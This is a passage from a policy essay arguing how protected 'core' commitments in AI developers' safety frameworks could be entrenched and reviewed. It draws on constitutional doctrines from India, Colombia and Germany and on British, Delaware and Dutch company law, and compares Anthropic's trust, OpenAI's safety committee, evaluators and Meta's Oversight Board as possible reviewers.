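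Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will copy the loosening without the new reporting. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying its most capable models.

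### Under a listed core

A list of protected commitments written in 2023 would almost certainly have included the duty to hold back, because Anthropic described the whole policy as a commitment to it. A reviewer would have compared the two texts and voided the change.

Anthropic's best reply is that the list would also have included the exception, which version 3.0 only made more prominent. But the exception applied only when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic justified the rewrite with a problem it said had not yet arisen. The exception also let Anthropic lower particular safeguards, a smaller power than giving up the general duty.

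If the drafter had listed only the biological threshold and the safeguards already in place, however, the reviewer would have had to uphold Version 3.0, because it kept both.

### Under the basic structure doctrine

A reviewer following the Indian judges would look for features that the rest of the document depends on. Under version 2.2, Anthropic tested its models to learn whether they had crossed a threshold, and the threshold determined which safeguards were needed. If those safeguards were missing, Anthropic had to restrict the model or halt training. Without that requirement to restrict or halt, the tests would only provide information.

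The argument from *Minerva Mills* also fits well. Anthropic had given itself the power to lower its safeguards only under certain conditions. The board then used its general power to revise the policy to remove most of those conditions, much as India's Parliament tried to turn its limited amending power into an unlimited one.

A reviewer could uphold the rewrite on the ground that the old duty was always conditional and that a conditional duty survives in the new commitments about competitors. Indian judges let Parliament restrict and reorganise a basic feature as long as it remains recognisable. This argument would be persuasive if the conditions for delay were likely to occur, but in most realistic situations Anthropic will lack the evidence about competitors that those commitments require, and so will have no duty to delay.

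So the reviewer should void the change, but could follow the Indian practice of removing only the damaging part. The reviewer would then restore the duty to hold back and keep the Risk Reports. The Roadmap is harder to keep because Karnofsky considered it incompatible with the old policy. He thought staff need to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low.

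### Under the substitution test

Anthropic called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite", but it still commits itself to keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing reports, so thezvi exaggerates in saying that the policy contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". As before, the same officers propose changes and the same board approves them, staff can report violations, and an outsider checks compliance about once a year. On this evidence, the policy is a much weaker version of the old one, and a reviewer could reasonably uphold it.

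The argument for voiding is stronger if the reviewer considers the whole series of changes. Colombia's judges did this in 2010. Before ruling on another presidential re-election, they asked how an earlier one had already weakened the checks on the president. Anthropic's exception first covered extreme emergencies, then careless rivals in general. In 2026, dependence on rivals' conduct became the rule.

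Even then, a ruling would achieve little unless a contract had given the decision to someone other than Anthropic's board. In Colombia, a finding of substitution means that Congress must leave the decision to the people. Anthropic's board approves the policy and every revision to it, so the reviewer would be returning the decision to the body that had just made it.

### Under the object-and-purpose test

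This is the closest case of the four, because the answer depends on whose risk the policy was about. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. A revision that lets it release a model whose risk it considers unacceptable clearly impairs the purpose of that promise. In version 3.0, Anthropic says the risk from the whole industry is what matters, but a reviewer should not let a company justify a revision with a purpose that the revision itself introduced.

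Anthropic can answer that the old policy already had the wider purpose of limiting total risk. The old exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards when its own contribution to that risk would be small, which made sense only if total risk mattered. Anthropic also wanted the policy to be "exportable", so that other companies and regulators could adopt it, and a company that has fallen far behind its competitors may find it hard to set an example.

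If the reviewer accepted this, it would have to decide whether a lone pause makes the world less safe, a question about competitors and politics that it could not answer with much confidence. The result would then depend on who bears the burden of proof, which should be the company, as with any exception for competitors. Anthropic had not shown that the problem existed yet, so the reviewer should have voided the change and let the company try again with evidence. A reviewer who voided only revisions that "defeat" the purpose, rather than impair it, could have upheld the rewrite because the ASL-3 protections remained.

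### From April to November 2026

Versions 3.1 to 3.4 followed between April and July. In 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it to. It later wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, the test was whether a model significantly helped groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The test is now whether the model can stand in for scarce human experts.

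The Roadmap had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal on October 6, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing the system's results with those of paid outside testers. Anthropic set this goal and judged whether it had been met.

The more important change concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and the evaluator METR published an outside assessment of it on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*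 (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic was going public at the time, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording of its filings. The company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

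On November 30 Amodei announced several voluntary steps. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. It delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the pause is meant to let safety measures keep up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to work such as alignment, which aims to make models do what their developers intend.

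### What the old text would have required

It is uncertain whether Anthropic had crossed the old threshold, because the two policies measure acceleration differently. Both use "effective" compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. A model crossed the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such growth in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase.

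Under version 3.4, Anthropic asks whether the rate of progress has doubled, or will double, compared with the rate it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, rather than using a fixed number. In its example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, 81-fold growth counts as double the rate. So Anthropic could meet the new threshold and still be far below the old one. METR's comparison with 2024 and 2025 does not settle this, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

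If Anthropic had crossed the old threshold, it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case that the risk was acceptable, before training or deploying a model at that level. It would first have had to write the ASL-4 standard, which Karnofsky estimated could have taken years to meet.

Even if Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, version 2.2 allowed it to release a model with ASL-3 safeguards only after confirming that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds. Anthropic's uncertainty about Mythos 5.2 would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, though the uncertainty concerned the new definition. The old policy might have blocked that release.

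Anthropic might have been able to use the exception for careless rivals. It would have had to show that another developer was at or near the same threshold without equivalent protection, and then press the US government for regulation. Amodei is now proposing legislation, which comes close to meeting the second condition.

Version 3.4 required much less. Once the new threshold is met, heavily redacted Risk Reports must undergo outside review, but Anthropic must delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. In November, Anthropic delayed training to improve security and alignment, which resembles what the old policy demanded. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to meet a standard it had already published before ending the delay, whereas now the delay can end once Anthropic is satisfied.

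### Did the pause prove anyone right?

Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic declared the threshold met before it judged that any released model had met it. He predicted that a company would do this once such an admission no longer forced it into a very long pause. But there are other explanations. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose this kind of risk, and METR had published its doubts five days earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also notes mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

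thezvi had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A delay of six weeks does not yet meet that standard, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to think it expensive. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself had recommended. If the delay lasts well beyond January, thezvi may have to reconsider.

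The pause weakens Anthropic's case for the rewrite, because the company slowed down for weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It doesn't refute Karnofsky, who objected to a commitment that could mean pausing for years, which nobody has tried. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. When Anthropic decides in January whether its security is good enough to start training, outsiders will have no published standard for judging the decision.

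## Who could act as the reviewer?

A company could draft a good protected core and still have nobody to enforce it. Constitutional courts can void amendments because they have judges with secure tenure, legal powers to obtain the facts, and rules about who may sue. Private bodies have only some of these. The existing candidates are Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a safety committee at OpenAI, outside evaluators, the auditors that Illinois will soon require, and the board Meta created to judge its decisions about online posts.

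### What a reviewer would need

Germany's constitutional judges serve a single twelve-year term, and each needs a two-thirds majority in one of the two chambers of parliament. A government therefore cannot appoint its preferred judges alone, and nobody can reward a judge with a second term. The reviewer's members would need similar protection, with long single terms, removal only for misconduct and a budget that the company pays in advance.

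The reviewer must also be able to find out what a revision does. The tenfold definition of "meaningful help", for instance, looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the trial results. A court can order the government to hand over files and can question experts, but a private reviewer has these powers only if the company grants them by contract. The contract should give the reviewer access to test results and the internal discussion of the revision, and the right to interview the staff who ran the tests.

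Courts usually wait for someone to bring a case. In Germany, the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to review an amendment, and so can individuals whose rights it affects. Any Colombian citizen can challenge an amendment. Waiting for a challenge works less well for a safety framework, because the people a weak revision endangers may never hear of it, and the employees who understand it may fear losing their jobs if they object. It would be safer for the company to send every revision to the reviewer, which could clear the trivial ones in a day or two. The company then couldn't avoid review by calling a change minor. Employees and outside evaluators should still be able to ask for a closer look.

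The reviewer also needs a standard that includes a test for damage to the core, a rule about how far to trust the company, and a voting rule. It could reasonably accept the company's measurements unless it found a specific fault in them, and still make the company prove that an exception applies. Turkey's Constitutional Court now needs two-thirds of the participating judges to annul an amendment, which protects parliament from a narrow majority of judges. The same voting rule would be almost pointless for a small panel, since two-thirds of three members is just a majority.

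Turkish members of parliament have only ten days after publication to challenge the form of an amendment. India has no comparable limit, and its Supreme Court decided in 2007 that it could review statutes that Parliament had shielded from challenge since 1973. A company could not plan around that much uncertainty, so the reviewer needs a deadline. But if a revision takes effect automatically when the reviewer misses the deadline, the company gains by answering questions slowly. The review period should therefore start only when the reviewer has everything it asked for.

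### Before or after, void or send back

Most courts review amendments that are already in force, as India's Supreme Court did with the Forty-second Amendment. But Colombia's Constitutional Court must review a law calling a constitutional referendum before the vote takes place, so it was able to block Uribe's bid for a third term before the campaign began.

For revisions that weaken safeguards, the Colombian order is better. If a developer publishes a model's weights under a revision that the reviewer later voids, nobody can get the weights back. But in an early review, the reviewer has to predict how the company will use the new text, and some loopholes become visible only when a model passes through them. The reviewer should be able to reopen its decision when that happens. The company and the reviewer will also sometimes disagree about whether a revision weakens safeguards.

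The reviewer could send a revision back with reasons instead of voiding it, and let the company try again. This suits a revision with a good purpose but careless wording. In 2004 Germany's Constitutional Court gave parliament more than a year to repair the statute on bugging homes, and the police could keep using the faulty provisions meanwhile as long as they respected the protected core of private life. A reviewer should be stricter in the interim. If the weaker text applied during redrafting, the company could release its next model under it and then accept the correction.

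### How the candidates compare

The table covers the bodies as they stand, including the powers they use for purposes other than reviewing revisions.

| Body | Security of its members | Access to facts | Who can start a review | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's LTBT | One-year renewable terms; trustees choose trustees | Risk Reports, and notice of some major actions | The trustees | Replace a majority of the board |
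| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | Broad, with a seat as observer on the company's board | The committee | Halt the release of a model |
| Outside evaluators | None, unless a contract provides it | What the company agrees to show | The company or, at Anthropic, the LTBT | Publish criticism |
| Illinois auditors | The law requires an audit every year | Depends on the law's detailed rules | Automatic | Report |
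| Meta's Oversight Board | Three-year terms, at most three | Case files from Meta | Users or Meta | Binding rulings on individual posts |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT is the obvious first candidate, because Anthropic created it to hold the company to its mission. Its trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the other three as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard. The fifth seat was empty in late October 2026. All four trustees have other work. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they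 would need their own technical staff to judge a change in a capability threshold.

The trustees' tenure is much less secure than a judge's. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. This keeps management from choosing its own overseers, but a trustee who disagrees with the others could lose their seat within a year. Anthropic has also described the trustees as choosing their colleagues "in consultation with Anthropic".

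The trust's main power is over the board. It elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, confirms that the trust can generally remove them too. Its special share carries no votes on other matters that go to a general shareholder vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

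Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic's safety framework, however, does not let the trustees block revisions to it; they are only consulted. They have been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers since version 3.2, in April 2026.

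The trustees could still respond to a bad revision by removing the directors who voted for it and electing others who would restore the old text. This threat is serious, but it is a poor substitute for voiding the revision, which would stay in force while the trustees looked for new directors, who would be free to make up their own minds. The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. On October 7, 2026, before Anthropic's shares were listed, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie.

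A deeper problem is that the trustees would be judging the work of directors they had picked themselves. Voiding a revision would in effect mean admitting a mistake in their own appointments. A court would have some trouble voiding parliament's amendments for the same reason if it had appointed most of parliament. The trust might do better to choose the reviewer instead of reviewing revisions itself, much as it now approves the outsiders who examine Risk Reports.

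It would also need a more precise standard. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Experts told the Associated Press that this leaves the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Trustees guided only by the mission could have concluded in good faith in February 2026 that abandoning the promise to hold back served humanity better than keeping it.

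### Who can overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and directors could do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this third route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees, and they designed the required supermajority to increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

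The override was not in the company's charter. When loops read the charter that applied before the share sale, the only provision for converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. From this, loops concluded that the mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A company that wants outsiders to rely on its reviewer would need to publish the terms on which it can remove that reviewer.

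The 2026 filings changed who holds the votes. A single share, owned by a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders, now carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Other employees receive a separate class of stock that, according to Anthropic, can vote "only on certain limited matters". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg notes that the trust's share has no expiry date, but that only means its powers will not lapse by themselves.

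Two of those founders are the chief executive, who proposes revisions to the safety framework, and the president, who chairs the board that approves them. The people with the most reason to resent a ruling would therefore hold half the power to remove the body that made it. The employees hold the other half and could be a real check, since many joined because of Anthropic's promises about safety. But their pay depends on the company's success, and OpenAI's experience is discouraging. After its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fortune (2026) recounts that the board had to reinstate him and that the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

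The founders' share loses its special vote once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, though he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". So the trust might become a stronger reviewer just when the people who made the original promises have left.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

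In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, could have opposed the plan but accepted it in return for written commitments. Several of these concern the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

Under these terms, the committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer and see its safety information. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes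 to its governance.

These are stronger powers over models than the LTBT has. If OpenAI raised a threshold so far that a dangerous model fell below it, the committee could let the revision stand and still block the model's release, which would deny the revision much of its practical effect. However, it would have to do this for each model, and the weaker text would still govern everything the committee did not examine.

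The committee does not have to defend any particular commitment. It can decide that a release is safe enough under the new rules without asking whether the company promised more under the old ones. No one outside OpenAI can require it to consider a revision. Its members are also directors of the foundation, which appoints and removes the company's directors, so they have some of the LTBT's difficulty in judging people their own organization chose.

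### Evaluators and auditors

METR and similar organisations can check a company's technical claims, which trustees and directors usually cannot do. In November 2026, for example, METR questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below a warning threshold. But Anthropic's redactions hid part of the argument from the public, and neither the company nor its board has to act on an outside reviewer's criticism.

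An embedded evaluator would work inside the developer, with continuing access to its systems and staff. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but to make most of its other proposals for slowing the frontier conditional on the rest of the industry. An embedded evaluator would be very valuable as a reviewer because they could learn that a company was nearing a threshold weeks before it proposed to change that threshold. Similar timing made Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite look suspicious. However, evaluators who share an office with a team for a year may come to share its view of what is reasonable.

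Evaluators would be better as fact-finders than as judges. Deciding whether three capability thresholds are all essential to a framework is a matter of interpretation, and a good tester may have no special skill at it. Engineers would also be less candid with an evaluator that could block their company's revisions. In court, experts testify and judges rule. Evaluators could similarly give evidence to a separate reviewer, who would make the decision.

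Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, and a developer cannot cancel them when they become inconvenient, as it could with a voluntary evaluation.

But auditors normally check whether a company followed its rules, so a company could pass more easily after loosening them. An annual audit may also come late, since a revision adopted just after one audit could be in force for almost a year before the next. Legislators could fix part of this with a modest added requirement that auditors compare each revised framework with the previous one and report which models the new text would let through. To make auditors reviewers rather than reporters, a further law would have to make revisions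 ineffective without their approval. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which makes auditors poorly suited to hold that power.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board looks most like a court, though it deals with posts on Facebook and Instagram and has no authority over AI safety. Meta announced the board's charter in 2019, and the board issued its first decisions in January 2021. Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board judges cases by Meta's policies and values and by human rights standards, normally within 90 days. Meta must carry out the board's decision on the post unless doing so would break the law. Meta funds the board through a trust with an initial $130 million, so the board does not need Meta to approve a new budget after an unwelcome decision.

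In its best-known case, in May 2021, the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta, then called Facebook, had made it indefinite, a penalty that wasn't in the company's rules. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and it settled on two years. A company might dislike getting back part of a decision it had asked the board to make, but the result was a penalty with a stated length and published criteria for ending it.

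Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions only about individual posts. It can recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must reply but need not agree. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its policy on hateful conduct. That April the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The board had no power to suspend them, and it had to decide later cases partly by the rewritten rules.

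An AI company that copied this design would have a reviewer that could forbid a particular release but couldn't stop the company from rewriting the rule it applied. The board's procedures are still worth copying, especially its advance funding, fixed deadlines, published reasons and openness to outside complaints. A drafter would have to add the power to review the rules themselves.

### Could any of them void a revision today?

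None of these bodies can void a revision to a safety framework. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes nearest, because it can stop conduct that a weaker framework would allow and because OpenAI promised public officials that it would have this power. To become a full reviewer, it would need a protected core to apply, a duty to examine every revision before it took effect, and members who were not also directors. OpenAI would also have to accept that a revision the committee rejected had no force, which it could do now by redrafting its rules. OpenAI's promises show that a leading developer will give a safety body a veto over its products when officials with leverage ask for one.

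Anthropic could create a similar reviewer starting from its trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and already choose outside experts. The trustees could appoint a separate panel for long single terms, with embedded evaluators to establish the facts, and the board could agree to be bound by the panel's rulings. The panel would then be independent of the directors whose revisions it judged, though the trust would still have appointed its members.

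### A reviewer's own foundations

Any reviewer a company chose would get its authority from a document that somebody can change. The LTBT depends on a trust agreement and a charter. OpenAI's committee depends on undertakings that the two attorneys general could agree to relax, and both are elected officials whose successors may care less. The Illinois legislature can repeal SB 315. Constitutional courts have a milder form of the same problem, since two-thirds majorities can change even the German rules on judges' terms.

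A third party's consent to changes in the reviewer's powers is probably a better safeguard than the reviewer's own. The company and the reviewer could then correct a bad clause if, say, a regulator or a group of customers also agreed, and neither could do it alone. Meta's charter for the Oversight Board requires the reviewer's consent, since Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the trustees who manage its funds must all agree to such a change. The danger of requiring the reviewer's consent is that nobody may be able to remove it. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board for its social mission when Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000. After Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states withdrew pension fund investments worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune. The legal scholar Jesse Fried complained to the magazine that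 the directors could do as they liked and "couldn't easily be removed". India's dispute over judicial appointments is another reason not to let the reviewer rule on who its members should be.

A company can also get around a reviewer without amending its rules. In 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling in places where Ben & Jerry's independent board had wanted to stop. The board kept its powers, but they did not cover the licensee's sales. An AI developer could similarly move a model to a subsidiary or partner outside its framework, leave the reviewer's seats vacant or answer its questions late. A drafter can remove much of the incentive to do this by applying the core commitments to any company that receives the model, and by preventing revisions that weaken a safeguard from taking effect while the reviewer lacks members or information.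 An obstructive company would then remain under its old rules, though these bind it only if the law will enforce them.

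## Can company law make a commitment unamendable?

A safety framework usually has little legal standing because it is normally a board policy, which the board can replace by passing another resolution. A developer can protect a commitment better by moving it into the company's constitution (the articles of association in Britain, or the certificate of incorporation, also called the charter, in Delaware). Directors must follow that document and cannot change it alone.

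The company could leave the framework as a board policy and add a short article that bars the board from weakening a named commitment without the reviewer's consent. This would be better than copying the commitment itself into the articles, because every correction to a threshold would then need a shareholder vote and judges would have to interpret technical phrases about AI. Shareholders could still amend the article, and they may want the weaker text more than the directors do. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how hard the article is to amend.

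### How Britain entrenches an article

Under section 21 of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), a company amends its articles by special resolution, which needs at least 75 percent of the votes. Section 22 lets the articles entrench particular provisions by setting stricter conditions for changing them, such as a 90 percent vote. But the members (in most companies, the shareholders) can still change an entrenched provision if they all agree, and so can a court with the power to alter articles. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) state that a company therefore may not provide that an entrenched article "can never be repealed or amended".

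Sections 23 and 24 make the restriction public. The company must tell the registrar of companies when it adds or removes an entrenched provision. Whenever it later files an amendment to its articles, it must certify that it followed its own rules. The registrar may accept the certificate as sufficient evidence, so the registry would not check whether a reviewer had really consented.

Section 22(2) would allow a company to entrench a provision only when it was formed or with the agreement of all its members, but it had still not come into force by August 2025. *The Companies Act 2006 and Limited Liability Partnerships (Transitional Provisions and Savings)* (2009) removed it from the list of provisions that took effect on October 1, 2009. A special resolution, which needs a 75 percent majority, is therefore enough to entrench a provision, as the law firm Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in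 Articles of Association* explains. That majority can, for example, require a 90 percent majority for later changes. Roznai denies that an amending body can entrench its own additions in this way, but a company can do it because a higher authority, the British Parliament, allows it. The lower threshold helps a developer with thousands of shareholders, whose unanimous agreement would be very hard to get.

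Victorian company law went much further. Under the Companies Act 1862, a company could not alter its memorandum, the founding document that stated its purposes, except to increase its share capital. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company formed to make railway equipment had no power to finance a railway in Belgium, and that even the unanimous consent of its shareholders could not validate the contract. This made the memorandum close to a court-enforced eternity clause. Companies responded by listing so many purposes that the list excluded almost nothing, and legislators later let them alter it. A company could put a rule in its memorandum and declare it unalterable until 2009, when the Companies Act 2006 turned such rules into entrenched articles.

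### Votes, class rights and side agreements

Judges were once hostile to any restriction on amending articles. Jaffey's *Restraining the Exercise of Corporate Statutory Powers* recounts that in 1879 a court refused to enforce an article that made another article unalterable, and that in 1905 a judge disregarded a requirement for a four-fifths majority. Jaffey, who wrote before the 2006 Act, thought these judges had misread the statute, which could equally be read as giving companies a power to amend that they were free to restrict. Section 22 of the 2006 Act largely adopts that view, although it does not allow an absolute ban on amendment.

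It is less clear whether an article can require an outsider's consent to amendments. In 1969 Lord Justice Russell remarked that an article forbidding any alteration without the consent of "X" would be ineffective. Section 22 now seems to allow such an article, since consent is a condition stricter than a special resolution, and Myerson gives third-party consent as an example of entrenchment. But if X holds no shares, the members can still amend the article without X's consent by agreeing unanimously.

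Russell made his remark in *Bushell v Faith*, a case that also suggests a way round the problem. A brother and his two sisters each held 100 shares in a property company. The law let shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, whatever the articles provided. But one article gave a director's shares three votes each on a resolution to remove that director, so when the sisters tried to remove their brother, he outvoted them by 300 to 200. According to the speeches reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office*, Lord Reid called the article "obviously designed to evade" the statute but reluctantly upheld it. Lord Donovan reasoned that legislators had always left companies free to allocate votes as they pleased.

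A company could use the same device to protect a commitment by issuing the reviewer one share that pays no dividends and normally carries one vote. On any resolution to amend the protected article, the share would carry enough votes to defeat it. If the other shares carried 300 million votes, the reviewer would need slightly more than 100 million to keep the other shareholders below 75 percent of the vote.

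The share could also form a class of its own. Under the Companies Act, unless the articles provide otherwise, a company can change the rights of a class only with the consent of three-quarters of that class. The holder of a single special share can therefore veto changes to that share's rights. The reviewer would also be a member, so the members could not agree unanimously without its consent.

The news agency Reuters created something similar when it went public in 1984. A separate company with independent trustees holds a "Founders Share", whose votes it can use to defend the agency's editorial independence. The articles also barred any shareholder from owning more than 15 percent. When the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees agreed to waive that limit for the family that controls Thomson. They may well have been right, but the protection depended on their judgment.

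Shareholders can also make promises to each other outside the articles. In *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992), a bank, four executives and the brick company they owned had agreed that the company would issue no new shares unless they all consented. The House of Lords held that the company's promise was invalid because it restricted a power given to the company by statute, but that the shareholders' promises to each other about how they would vote were valid. Such promises don't bind people who buy shares later, so they are of little use when ownership is spread widely, but they could be powerful when a few people hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders do. Delaware enforces voting agreements between stockholders, so if the reviewer also held stock, the founders could promise the reviewer that they would vote against weakening a protected commitment.

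A contract with an outsider gives weaker protection. In December 1933 Southern Foundries appointed Mr Shirlaw managing director for ten years. New owners then adopted articles that let them remove any director, and in 1937 they removed him. The House of Lords awarded him damages, but Lord Atkin thought the company broke the contract by using the new articles, not by adopting them. A customer that bought a model because of a safety promise would probably also have a claim for money after the promise was broken.

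Judges will not protect an unentrenched article merely because it was important. In *Shuttleworth v Cox* (1927), a company had appointed its directors for life, but the shareholders amended the articles so that a director had to leave if the others asked him to in writing. The Court of Appeal upheld the change. It would have intervened only if no reasonable person could have thought the change benefited the company.

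### Delaware, the Netherlands and India

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. There, the board must propose a charter amendment before the holders of a majority of all the voting stock can approve it. Stockholders cannot start the process, so directors who support a commitment in the charter can protect it by not proposing a change.

A charter can require more than a bare majority to amend a provision, and Delaware law then requires the same larger vote to remove that requirement. A bare majority therefore cannot repeal a two-thirds rule and then amend what it protected. Portugal's parliament used a similar two-step process to amend some of the principles its constitution listed as unamendable. Delaware's statute does not specify whether a charter can forbid an amendment altogether. In *Jones Apparel v Maxwell Shoe* (2004), a judge left open whether a charter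 could take away the board's power to approve amendments. A developer that relied on a complete ban would risk a court refusing to enforce it.

Requiring an outsider's consent looks safer. A Delaware charter can make its provisions depend on a named person's decision. Since August 2024, a Delaware corporation can also promise a current or future stockholder not to take a particular step without someone else's approval. Legislators added this power after a court struck down such an agreement at the investment bank Moelis. So a Delaware developer, unlike the brick company, could itself make a binding promise to a reviewer that held one share, as long as the promise did not conflict with the charter.

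Public benefit corporation status adds little protection. Until 2020 such a company needed a two-thirds vote to give up the status. It now needs only an ordinary majority unless its charter requires more. Only stockholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, so a member of the public endangered by a model could not. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

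A Dutch company's articles may exclude their own amendment, but this is weaker than an eternity clause because the shareholders can still amend them by a unanimous vote at a meeting that represents all the issued capital. One absent shareholder is enough to prevent this in a listed company, but the exclusion does not constrain a sole owner. Dutch law also bars amendments that harm rights the articles give to people who are not shareholders, unless the holder consents or the article granting the right reserved the power to change it. Article 37(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives similar protection to a state that is not a party to a treaty.

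The Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, is even harder to change. It has no members, and its board may change its governing document only if that document allows it. Otherwise only a court can change it, and only if leaving it unchanged would have consequences the founders could not reasonably have wanted. Such a foundation could hold the reviewer's share. It would have no owner, and a judge could still correct a serious mistake.

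India's Companies Act 2013 borrows the British idea of entrenchment with two differences. After formation, a private company needs the agreement of all its members to entrench an article, but a public company needs only a special resolution. The Act also lacks the British rule that all the members together can override an entrenched article, so it is uncertain whether the members of an Indian company could override an outsider's veto.

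### Outside consent with a statute behind it

English charities are the closest working model of a reviewer. Many charities are companies, but the Companies Act makes their power to amend their articles subject to the Charities Act 2011. Three kinds of amendment need the prior written consent of the Charity Commission, the regulator:

- a change to the charity's purposes
- a change to who receives its property if it closes
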